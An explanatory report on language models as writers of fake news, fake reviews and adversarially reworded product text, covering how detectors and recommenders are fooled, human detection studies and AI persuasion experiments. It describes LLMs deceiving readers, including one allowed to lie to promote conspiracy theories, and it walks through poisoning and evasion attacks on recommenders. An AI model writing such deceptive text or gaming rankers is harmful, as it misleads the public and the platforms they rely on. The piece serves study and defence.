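# Language models as writers of deceptive text: fake news, manipulated recommendations, and why the text is hard to catch

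## What is attacked, and with what kind of text?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, which also enables it to write. People can use it to produce false or manipulative text: fake news (false or misleading accounts presented as news reports), reviews from invented customers, and product descriptions tuned to climb a shop's rankings. Some of this text goes directly to human readers. Much of it must first get past software, either classifiers that screen for falsehood or recommenders, the systems that rank articles, posts and products for each user. Both rely largely on wording, which an LLM can change with little effort.

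Before 2019, people wrote most online disinformation by hand. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that could write an article to match a given headline, date and website name. The paper treats the problem as a game between an adversary, who wants fake stories that look real to people and to software, and a verifier, who has unlimited real news to learn from but only a few fakes by any one adversary. Paid raters gave articles from known propaganda sites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and gave Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the higher score largely reflects style. The best existing classifiers told Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, where guessing gets 50%. A classifier built from Grover reached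 92% after training on 5,000 machine-written articles. Fake reviews soon followed. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) describes work by Adelani and colleagues, who got the early language model GPT-2 to write reviews that could deceive online shoppers, and found that neither GPT-2 nor Grover could detect them accurately. Grover's largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and cost about 25,000 US dollars to train. The largest models now have trillions of parameters, so these results don't show what current systems can do.

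### How a language model writes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "so long and thanks for". Given those words, a language model returns a probability for every possible next word: in their illustration, 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To write, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes a new set. If it drew "all", the word "the" now has probability 0.77. A few hundred rounds of this make a news article. (Strictly, the unit is the token, a word or part of a word.)

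A prompt is the beginning of a text that the model continues. Answers usually follow questions in the training data, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question, and an article is a likely continuation of a headline. Developers strengthen this effect by training the model further on instructions and responses. They then train it towards answers that people prefer, partly so that it will decline harmful requests, but this last step does not always work. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which users still elicited fake news from models with such safeguards.

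Models learn many facts by learning to predict the next word, since a model that has learned arithmetic better predicts the word after "the square root of 4 is". But sampling likely words doesn't involve checking whether the finished sentence is true, and a false headline has likely continuations too, so a model can extend it into an article.

The standard measure of how predictable a text is to a given model is its perplexity. For a text of N words,

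$$\text{perplexity}(w_1 \dots w_N) = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each in the light of the words before it. The inverse makes surprising texts score high, and the Nth root makes long and short texts comparable.

If a model gives the four words of "The mayor resigned yesterday" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, their product is 0.0001. The inverse of that is 10,000, and the fourth root of 10,000 is 10. The sentence's perplexity is therefore 10, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely words each time. If "yesterday" is replaced with "sideways", at a probability of 0.00001, that one odd word raises the perplexity to 100.

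Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, show this with a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, while one that gives red a probability of 80% and the other colours 10% each has a perplexity of 1.89. A report that a fake has low perplexity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was used to measure it.

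The perplexity of machine-written text depends on how the words are drawn as well as on which model supplies the probabilities. When Zellers and colleagues used Grover to measure the perplexity of its own output, text drawn freely from its probabilities was less predictable than human news, and the gap widened as articles got longer. Each unlikely word drawn takes the text further from anything in Grover's training data. Cutting off the least likely words at every step brought the perplexity down again.

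### How a detector reaches a verdict

A fake-news detector is a classifier that takes in text and estimates the probability that it is false. Zellers and colleagues turned Grover into a classifier in a typical way. They put a special marker at the end of each article and ran the article through the network, which condensed everything before the marker into a list of numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. During training, the classifier is shown labelled articles, and the weights are adjusted to make the right label more probable.

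Their labels were "human" and "machine", so the result is a machine-text detector, which estimates whether a human or a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true. The same construction with the labels "real" and "fake" gives a fake-news detector.

Suppose such a detector gives an invented story a score of 1.2. The usual conversion from score to probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives a 77% chance that the story is fake, so a platform that blocks anything above 50% would block it. If someone rewrites the same invented story in a drier style and the score falls to −0.4, the probability falls to 40% and the platform lets it through.

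Rewording a fake story can change a detector's score even if the false claim stays the same, depending on what the detector learned in training. This kind of detector uses only the article's text. If most fakes in its training set were breathless and most real reports quoted named officials, a breathless tone and a lack of quotes will raise the article's score for being fake, whether or not the event took place. Zellers and colleagues said their own classifiers relied mainly on patterns in the distribution of words and made little use of evidence. The classifiers had no way to check whether a story fit what else is known, as a human checker can.

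### How a recommender ranks

The classic way to recommend things is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from what similar users liked. It needs a record of clicks, ratings or purchases, and a new item has none. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it is severe in news. In *MIND*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2020) collected six weeks of click logs from a million Microsoft News users, covering about 161,000 articles. They found that more than 84.5% of the articles stayed in circulation for less than two days, so an article is usually stale by the time it has a useful click history.

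So news recommenders lean on the text. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, describe the usual design:

1. A news encoder turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A user encoder combines the embeddings of the articles that a user has already read into a single embedding for the user.
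3. A predictor compares the user's embedding with that of each candidate article and gives the candidate a score.
4. The system sorts the candidates by score and displays them in that order.

During training, the system adjusts its encoders so that the articles people clicked rank highest. Engineers then freeze the system and deploy it. According to *PP-Rec* (2021), many systems compare the two lists using the dot product, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the results.

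Here is the whole process with made-up embeddings of three numbers each. A user has read two articles, with embeddings (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3, 0.0). Averaging them gives a user embedding of (0.8, 0.2, 0.1). (Real user encoders learn how much weight each past article deserves.) Three new articles compete for the top of the page:

| Article | Embedding | Calculation | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
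| A | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.00 | 0.74 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.03 | 0.53 | 2 |
| C | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.04 | 0.30 | 3 |

Now the publisher of article B rewords it, and the encoder turns the new version into (0.8, 0.5, 0.4). Its score becomes 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.78, and B overtakes A. The user's tastes and the other two articles have not changed, and nobody has clicked on anything.

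The text involved can be very short. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues gave the news recommenders only headlines, which average between eleven and twelve words. The best system, which learned its own representation of the wording, still scored 67.8 on a measure where 50 is chance and 100 means clicked and unclicked articles are perfectly separated. An older method that combined user and article identities with weighted word counts scored 59.9.

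Text-based ranking has since spread well beyond news. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a LinkedIn system that picks 2,000 suggested posts for a member out of hundreds of millions. A version of Meta's LLaMA 3 model embeds both members and posts from text alone. In a live test, the system raised engagement substantially, with significant gains among newer members. Other designs skip embeddings and put the user's history and the candidate item into a prompt as plain text, and the LLM scores the item directly.

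Recommenders that read item text still have trouble with new items, which is known as the cold-start problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (2026) reports that standard first-stage systems put the right item in their shortlist of 200 only 4.6% to 22.9% of the time, in large part because so many of the right items were new. LLMs helped mainly where items came with a lot of text, and where the right item was already on the shortlist. An attacker presumably faces the same bottleneck, since wording that would influence the final ranking has no effect if the item is never shortlisted.

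### Text written to hit a target

The rewording of article B is a small example of adversarial text, which is text that someone has optimised to produce a particular result while still looking normal. The idea comes from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original but changes a model's prediction to the one the attacker wants.

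For recommenders, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) writes this out as an optimisation problem. To promote a set of items, the attacker looks for new descriptions that achieve

$$\max \sum_{i} \Delta\,\text{Exposure}(i)$$

where exposure is the share of users who see item i among their top recommendations and Δ is the change that the rewriting brings about. Two limits keep the text inconspicuous. The attacker may alter, for example, at most 10% of a description's tokens, and a program that compares meanings must rate the old and new versions at least 0.80 alike. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024) sets a similar problem in which the attacker may change only an item's title.

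These limits help the attacker avoid notice, but they don't keep the text accurate. Adding the single word "waterproof" to a long description of a jacket would probably satisfy both limits, even if the jacket isn't waterproof.

The same method covers the other uses of deceptive text, but the targets and constraints differ. The text may be meant to change what a human reader believes, how a detector classifies it, or where a ranker places an item in a list. A fake story written from scratch has no original to stay close to, so it only has to read like news, whereas a rewritten fake has to keep its false claim. Wei and colleagues describe a family of attacks that change the style, sentiment or signs of credibility of a text but keep its deceptive meaning.

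A successful fake often has to work on all three audiences, since it must pass screening and rank well before many people can read it. These goals can conflict. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) compares training an LLM to rewrite product descriptions so that items rank higher with prompting an LLM to do it. Training raised the items' ranks more, but prompting produced more fluent text.

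### What an attacker controls, and when the attack acts

The easiest text for an attacker to manipulate is their own. A publisher writes its own headlines and a seller edits its own product page, so neither has to break into anything. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) define a textual attack as subtle, malicious changes to an item's description, and they consider recommenders built on LLMs especially vulnerable to it. With more effort, an attacker can also open fake accounts and post fake ratings and reviews, which is known as a shilling attack. The attack in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) combines the two approaches by rewriting an item's title and planting plausible browsing histories in which the item appears alongside popular ones.

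Attackers also differ in how much they can see. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. Against the toy recommender above, such an attacker could see that the first number in the user's embedding counts most and search for wording that raises it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and uses the same interface as everyone else, rewording the article, checking where it ranks, and trying again. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge. For example, they may know the model's design but not its parameters. White-box results test the worst case. Black-box results are a better guide to what an ordinary seller or propagandist could do, and NIST calls these attacks the most practical.

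Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the input to a system that is already running, without changing the model. A poisoning attack changes the model by tampering with its training data. Hu and colleagues let machine-written news into a recommender at three points. In the candidate list, it competes directly with other articles, as the reworded article B did in the toy example. In a user's reading history, it shifts the user's embedding, and with it the score of every other article. In the training set, it alters the encoders, and so may change the scores of articles that the attacker never touched, even for users who never saw the fake.

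The same text can act at both stages. If a seller rewrites an item's description, the item may immediately rank somewhat higher in any system that recomputes its embeddings, and the new wording is then part of the data when the system next retrains.

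## Can readers tell machine-written fakes from the real thing?

A fake that gets past detection software still has to fool or persuade its readers. Some researchers ask readers whether a human or a machine wrote a text, others ask whether the text is true, and others measure whether it changes readers' opinions. These results can differ for the same text. For example, a reader may correctly guess that a chatbot wrote a leaflet about a tax proposal, not know whether its figures are right, and still end up more in favour of the tax.

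Most readers are close to chance at judging whether a person or a machine wrote a short text. When they judge whether a text is true, their accuracy ranges from no better than chance to about 70%. LLMs can change people's minds in experiments, though much less when people haven't agreed to a debate.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

Suppose four readers each judge 100 product reviews, half of them real and half fake.

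| Reader | Real reviews accepted (of 50) | Fakes caught (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everything | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Suspects everything | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Has some skill | 35 | 35 | 70% |

The first three readers cannot tell fake reviews from real ones, and all score 50%, but they would make different mistakes when shopping. The trusting reader accepts every fake, while the suspicious one rejects every real review. To see this difference, we need both error rates, the share of fakes accepted and the share of real reviews rejected. We can measure skill as the gap between the share of fakes and the share of real reviews that a reader calls fake. This gap is 70% minus 30%, or 40 points, for the skilled reader and zero for the other three.

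Accuracy also depends on the mix. If only 10 of the 100 reviews are fake, trusting everything scores 90%.

### Who wrote it?

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 British adults to judge whether 50 reviews of home and kitchen products were real or fake. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 wrote the other half, with instructions to imitate real reviews, including their spelling mistakes. Readers were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They called 35.8% of the fake reviews fake, but also 34.2% of the real ones. More confident readers were no more accurate.

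The more stars a review gave, the more likely the readers were to call it fake, whoever had written it. This rule of thumb helped them catch glowing fakes, but it also led them to reject glowing reviews from real customers and to believe fake complaints, which a seller could use to damage a competitor.

Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 British government estimate that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake. If a shop had 1,000 reviews, 100 of them fake, readers like these would flag about 36 of the fakes and 308 real reviews. Roughly one flagged review in ten would be fake, about the same as if the shop flagged reviews at random.

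LLMs did no better as judges. Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven models, three times each, and on average the models caught about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 scored 50% by calling every review real, like the trusting reader in the table. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, identified a fake in one of 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught the most, 30.7%, but it also called most of the real reviews fake, so a review it flagged was more likely to be real than fake. The models tended to judge longer reviews to be genuine. All seven date from early 2025 or before and had no training for this task, so the result is weak evidence about current models or purpose-built detectors.

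Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on a website. Participants read short news texts and used sliders to rate whether a human or a machine had written each one, whether it was true, and how well they knew the topic. Six LLMs had written the machine texts, ranging from GPT-4 to free models with 7 billion parameters. The average authorship ratings of human and machine texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). They conclude that people cannot tell the two apart.

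That is stronger than the test allows. A p-value of 0.38 means that if readers had no ability at all, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 38% of the time. The data therefore give no good reason to think that readers can tell. But they may simply be too thin to reveal an ability that exists. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, and the gap would be uncertain by about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. With a true gap of 0.3, a reader shown one text of each kind would rate the machine's as more machine-like about 58% of the time. That's a weak ability, but it isn't zero. To show that the texts are indistinguishable in practice, researchers would have to decide how small a gap counts as negligible, and then collect enough judgements of human writing to rule out anything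 larger. (The paper's figures also don't quite fit together. Its comparison of the six models implies 2,355 judgements of machine text, which is more than the stated total.)

An earlier paper from the same project, *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), shows how misleading small samples can be. It drew on 918 judgements by 154 people, and GPT-4 seemed to write far more like a human than any other model. On a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), GPT-4's texts averaged 0.20, and the next best model's averaged 0.44. In the larger sample, all six models fell between 0.44 and 0.55.

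*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 58.4% accuracy on machine-written text, but this doesn't show that readers do better than chance. According to the paper's counts, at most 83 of the 2,438 judgements were of human-written text. The 58.4% therefore mostly measures how often people correctly answered "machine", and someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 100%.

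The best evidence that some people can spot machine text comes from frequent LLM users. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked readers to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or machine-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on just one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine texts or made them sound more human.

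This seems to contradict Meng and colleagues, who found no link between familiarity with LLMs and accuracy. I suspect much of the difference comes from the task. Meng's readers, a cross-section of adults who rated their own familiarity, judged one short review at a time. The real reviews averaged 36 words and the fakes 66. A full article contains many more clues, and a vote among five experts cancels out individual mistakes. The evidence on familiarity with fake news is also mixed. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy in *Can Humans Tell?*, but in *Interrupting the Chain* they found that familiarity correlated with greater suspicion and hardly at all with accuracy.

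Some people can recognise machine writing, but a platform can't count on its ordinary users to do so. Correctly guessing whether a person or a machine wrote a text also doesn't show whether it is true.

### Is it true?

Readers are sometimes much better at judging whether an item is fake than at judging who wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain*, readers called 75.1% of machine-written fakes and 34.2% of machine-written true items fake. That is a gap of about 41 points, compared with 1.6 for Meng's readers on authorship. The models behind these texts are old, and several were small even at the time, so newer fakes may be harder to spot.

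The two judgements also seem to affect each other. Readers correctly identified 58.6% of the machine-written fakes as machine-written, but only 44.6% of the machine-written true stories. They may have been treating "this sounds false" as a sign that a machine wrote it. If so, a true article written by an LLM would easily pass as human work, and a site could build a reputation with such articles before publishing false ones. Loth and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

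Other experiments are less encouraging. For *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues held a competition at Penn State University in which 110 people used LLMs to create 252 fake stories. Another 84 people each judged nine of these fakes mixed with nine real articles, without using the internet. They caught about 60% of the fakes but also called a lot of real news fake. GPT-4o caught about as many fakes and was 68% better at recognising real stories, perhaps because it had seen similar reporting in training.

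Wang and colleagues suggest that warning participants about fakes made them suspicious. That can't be the whole explanation, since Meng and colleagues also told their readers to look for fakes, and those readers tended to trust what they read. People may expect more fakery in news than in reviews of kitchen goods, or the choice of real articles may have affected the results.

Readers did even worse in Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*. The researchers had GPT-4o write a false version of each of ten true South African news articles, then asked 89 people, 56 of them South African, to rate all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). On average, readers' ratings differed from the ideal rating by 52% of the largest possible distance.

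Giving all 20 articles the same rating would put a reader exactly 50% away from the correct answers. Always answering 5, for example, is perfect on the true articles and completely wrong on the fakes, while always answering 3 is halfway off on both. The participants did slightly worse than 50% because they found the fakes a little more credible than the true articles, at 3.37 against 3.27. With only ten articles of each kind, that small difference could easily be due to which stories the researchers picked, but the ratings show no sign that participants could tell the fakes from the true articles.

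Knowing the country didn't clearly help. South Africans' ratings were closer to the ideal than other participants' on true articles (40% away, compared with 52%) but further from it on fakes (62%, compared with 55%). They rated both kinds of article higher, so most of this looks like greater trust rather than better judgement. Local knowledge can also mislead readers when a fake keeps the real people and institutions but changes what they did.

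In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) tried to isolate the effect of machine rewriting by asking ten online workers to label news items as factual or not. The workers caught 40.7% of false items written by humans and 38.4% of false items that ChatGPT had paraphrased. They caught 24.2% of items from the same collection that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more convincing, and only 9.6% of news stories that ChatGPT had invented on request, with made-up names, dates and quotes that the workers had no way to check.

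Chen and Shu included no true items, so we know how many fakes the workers accepted but not how much real news they would have rejected. The same ten people judged every version, so comparing the versions is still useful, and it suggests that a more convincing style made false claims easier to accept. But real news in the same style might have gained just as much trust. In that case, the workers would have become more trusting without becoming worse at telling true from false.

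Readers who have some skill at spotting fakes may get worse at it as they judge more items. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30. In *Interrupting the Chain*, accuracy at judging whether items were fake fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30, while accuracy at judging authorship stayed at about 56%. Haste may matter too. In the same study, answers that took more than 34 seconds were right about truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for quicker ones.

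I would treat the fatigue finding as plausible but not established. In *Can Humans Tell?*, the median participant judged 12 items and at least three quarters stopped by the 22nd, so any result after item 30 comes from an unusually persistent minority. Neither paper followed the same individuals closely enough to separate tiredness from a change in who was still taking part. In Meng and colleagues' study, where every participant judged 50 reviews, accuracy rose slightly and levelled off at about 51.5% around the 35th review, but it was so close to chance throughout that it had little room to fall.

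### Does it change the reader's mind?

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Because persuasive text can be true, an experiment can show that LLMs are persuasive without showing that they spread falsehoods successfully.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in agreement with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

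The AI systems moved people 8.2 points more than members of the public did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, people could donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence.

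Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached for the rematch. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants barely noticed the inaccuracies. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

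In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM can persuade people of something false as easily as something true. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers allowed the LLM to lie and had it argue either for the theory or against it. It could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth.

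The same experiments give some grounds for hope. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more very large changes in belief than arguments for them, and later corrections undid the effect of the arguments for them. Instructing the LLM to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A propagandist, however, would leave out that instruction and use a different model.

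Telling readers who wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which messages moved participants' views on policies by almost 10 points. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference, even though most participants believed them. If that holds more widely, learning to recognise machine writing will not necessarily make readers harder to persuade.

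These figures probably overstate what a fake news article can do, since an article can't answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, more than a fixed message from the same model. The fixed message therefore moved opinions by about 7 points, which is still sizeable for a single text. Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

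People in these studies had also agreed to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

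Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the effects seen in studies have not carried over to the real world. The eight-week result is good evidence against the fear that an everyday assistant could quietly reverse its users' political views. It is weaker evidence about fake news, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas a publisher chooses the subject and can put out as many articles on it as a recommender system will distribute.

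## Why does the text seem true, and where does it mislead?

To be believed, a fake has to resemble the true things people read every day. LLMs do this easily because they learn to write by predicting ordinary text. Seven properties of their writing can help a false claim pass as true: fluency, fit to the topic and audience, imitation of news or review style, specific detail, partial truth, emotional framing, and variation with almost no effort. There is good evidence that LLM text can have these properties, but the evidence that each one makes readers believe the text is much less complete.

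### Likely wording and true wording

Training improves a model's predictions of the next word by lowering a number called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i} \log P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Each term in the training loss is small if the model gave a high probability to the word the writer used. No term measures whether the writer was telling the truth. Training favors true statements only indirectly, when many writers have made them. For example, many have written that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

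Local, recent and one-off facts have little support in the training data. Suppose a model has to continue "The town library closes at", and its training data barely mentions that library. It might give "5 p.m." a probability of 0.4, "6 p.m." 0.3, "8 p.m." 0.2 and "7 p.m." 0.1, because those are common closing times for libraries. If this library closes at 7, a time drawn from these made-up probabilities will be wrong nine times in ten, yet all four sentences read equally well. Chen and Shu produced the invented news stories they showed to readers by asking ChatGPT for a piece of news, without asking it to deceive anyone.

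Further training that rewards accuracy makes accidental errors rarer, and so does a search tool that lets the model look up facts such as opening hours. But someone who wants an article to give the wrong hours can put them in the request, and a model that complies will write natural sentences around them.

### A false report about library hours

Suppose the council of an imaginary town, Ashcombe, votes on 3 March to close its library at 5 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. on weekdays. The change starts on 1 April, and Saturday hours stay the same. Someone then publishes this report:

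| | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ashcombe Library will close at 5 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. on weekdays from 1 April. | True |
| 2 | The town council approved the change on 3 March. | True |
| 3 | The library will also stop opening on Saturdays. | Invented |
| 4 | "Hardly anyone comes in at the weekend," said Helen Marsh, the council's head of library services. | Invented |
| 5 | Many residents have complained about the cuts in recent weeks. | Uncheckable |
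| 6 | The library's opening hours are on the council's website. | True |

The deception is in sentence 3. Anyone who believes it will stay at home on a Saturday when the library is open. Sentence 4 gives a reason and names a person, Helen Marsh, to vouch for it. She does not exist, but few residents know who runs their library service. Sentence 5 is too vague to check because it names no residents and gives no date.

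The true sentences make the false one easier to accept. A reader who has already heard about the weekday hours sees them confirmed and has less reason to doubt the rest. Even sentence 6, which tells readers where to check, helps by making the writer seem to have nothing to hide, although anyone who checked would discover the fake.

The report could mislead readers even if every sentence were true. A writer could change sentence 3 to "The council's announcement does not say whether the library will keep opening on Saturdays" and remove the quote. The new sentence would be true, because the announcement covers only weekdays, but readers would think that Saturday opening was in doubt.

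### Partial truth

Longer articles show the same mixture. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent LLMs on 60 news topics. The models either invented an article or altered a real one, and an AI agent with web search checked the claims. The agent found support for about 96% of the claims in the real articles. In the altered articles, the figure ranged from 25% to 83% across seven methods of producing them, and was above 70% for four of the methods. In the invented articles, it ranged from about 10% to 53%.

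An article can be harmful even when a high share of its claims are supported. Half the sentences in the library report are true, but it still misleads readers about the one fact that would change their plans.

The invented articles also mixed real and false names. The real names mostly belonged to institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, and the false ones mostly to people quoted or listed as contacts. Sentence 4 follows this pattern, with a real council and an invented official. An LLM judge, calibrated against human ratings, scored how authoritative each article's sources looked. Articles scored higher when more of the people and organisations they named existed, but the scores were largely unrelated to whether the evidence supported the claims.

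LLMs may produce mostly true text even when someone asks them to mislead. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs from 2024 write misleading stories about recent events, and kept those that one of the four, GPT-4o-mini, rated as believable and likely to spread. Two people then checked 150 of these stories and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as demonstrably false. All eight misleading stories contained a made-up statistic that the researchers' instructions had introduced. The count of 114 is uncertain because the checkers often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, but they agreed completely on which stories were misleading or false.

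This result complicates research that treats everything an LLM writes in response to such a request as misinformation. If most of the text is true, readers who believe it are not making a mistake. The result also fits the altered library report, where any harm comes from what people assume after reading true sentences.

### Specific detail, and its absence

*Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of human and machine falsehoods, though it is now several years old. The researchers reduced 250 false claims about COVID-19 to outlines and had GPT-3 expand each one twice, once as news and once as an informal post. GPT-3 added details about who, what, when, where, why or how in 339 of the 500 texts (68%). One original said that, according to doctors, inhaling steam could eradicate the virus. In GPT-3's version, a named specialist at a real American hospital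 explained to a television channel how steam loosens secretions in the nose. The added details did not make the claim any better supported.

Such details can help false text pass the standard checks for spotting falsehoods. Zhou and colleagues compared 120 pairs of texts using questions that two veteran journalists wrote for the general public: who the sources are, what evidence they offer, and what other explanations are possible. GPT-3's fake news cited sources more often than the human originals did, and its texts acknowledged other explanations more often. About 13% of all the machine texts also admitted some uncertainty, for instance by calling for more research. A reader who asked these questions without looking up the sources would tend to trust the machine's version more.

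Kanaan and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. In a separate exercise with two smaller models, they compared neutral texts with texts the models wrote when asked for misinformation. Phrases such as "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months" appeared between 0.9 and 1.7 times per paragraph in the misinformation and never in the neutral texts. Sentence 5 of the library report is an example.

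The difference may come from the tasks. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 a specific falsehood and, where the original had cited evidence, told it what kind of evidence to include. Kanaan and colleagues asked for a slanted account of a real event. Citing either a named expert or an unnamed official can help a fake go undetected, because the expert's name impresses readers who don't look it up, and readers have no way to verify an unnamed source.

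Real articles can supply plausible details for fake ones. In *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), small language models turned real articles into fakes, using three similar real articles as a guide to tone and detail. They altered the facts in one of five ways: swapping names, distorting numbers or dates, reversing an outcome, inventing a cause, or adding false supporting detail. In one case, the original article said that police didn't yet know the cause of an explosion. The fake blamed a badly sealed gas line and attributed the claim to a city inspector. Giving a definite cause made the fake sound authoritative, whereas some of GPT-3's fakes had gained credibility by saying that something was not yet known.

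### More claims, more of them false

The best evidence that detail changes minds comes from research on political conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments with 19 LLMs and nearly 77,000 British adults, in which researchers tried eight persuasion strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

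Each additional checkable claim, true or false, was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that the number of claims also helped predict which human persuaders did best, so the pattern isn't unique to machines.

A checking program rated 81% of the LLMs' claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. If we round these counts to 25 and 10, telling the model to concentrate on information would double the number of accurate claims in a conversation, from about 8 to 16, and more than quadruple the number of inaccurate ones, from about 2 to 9.

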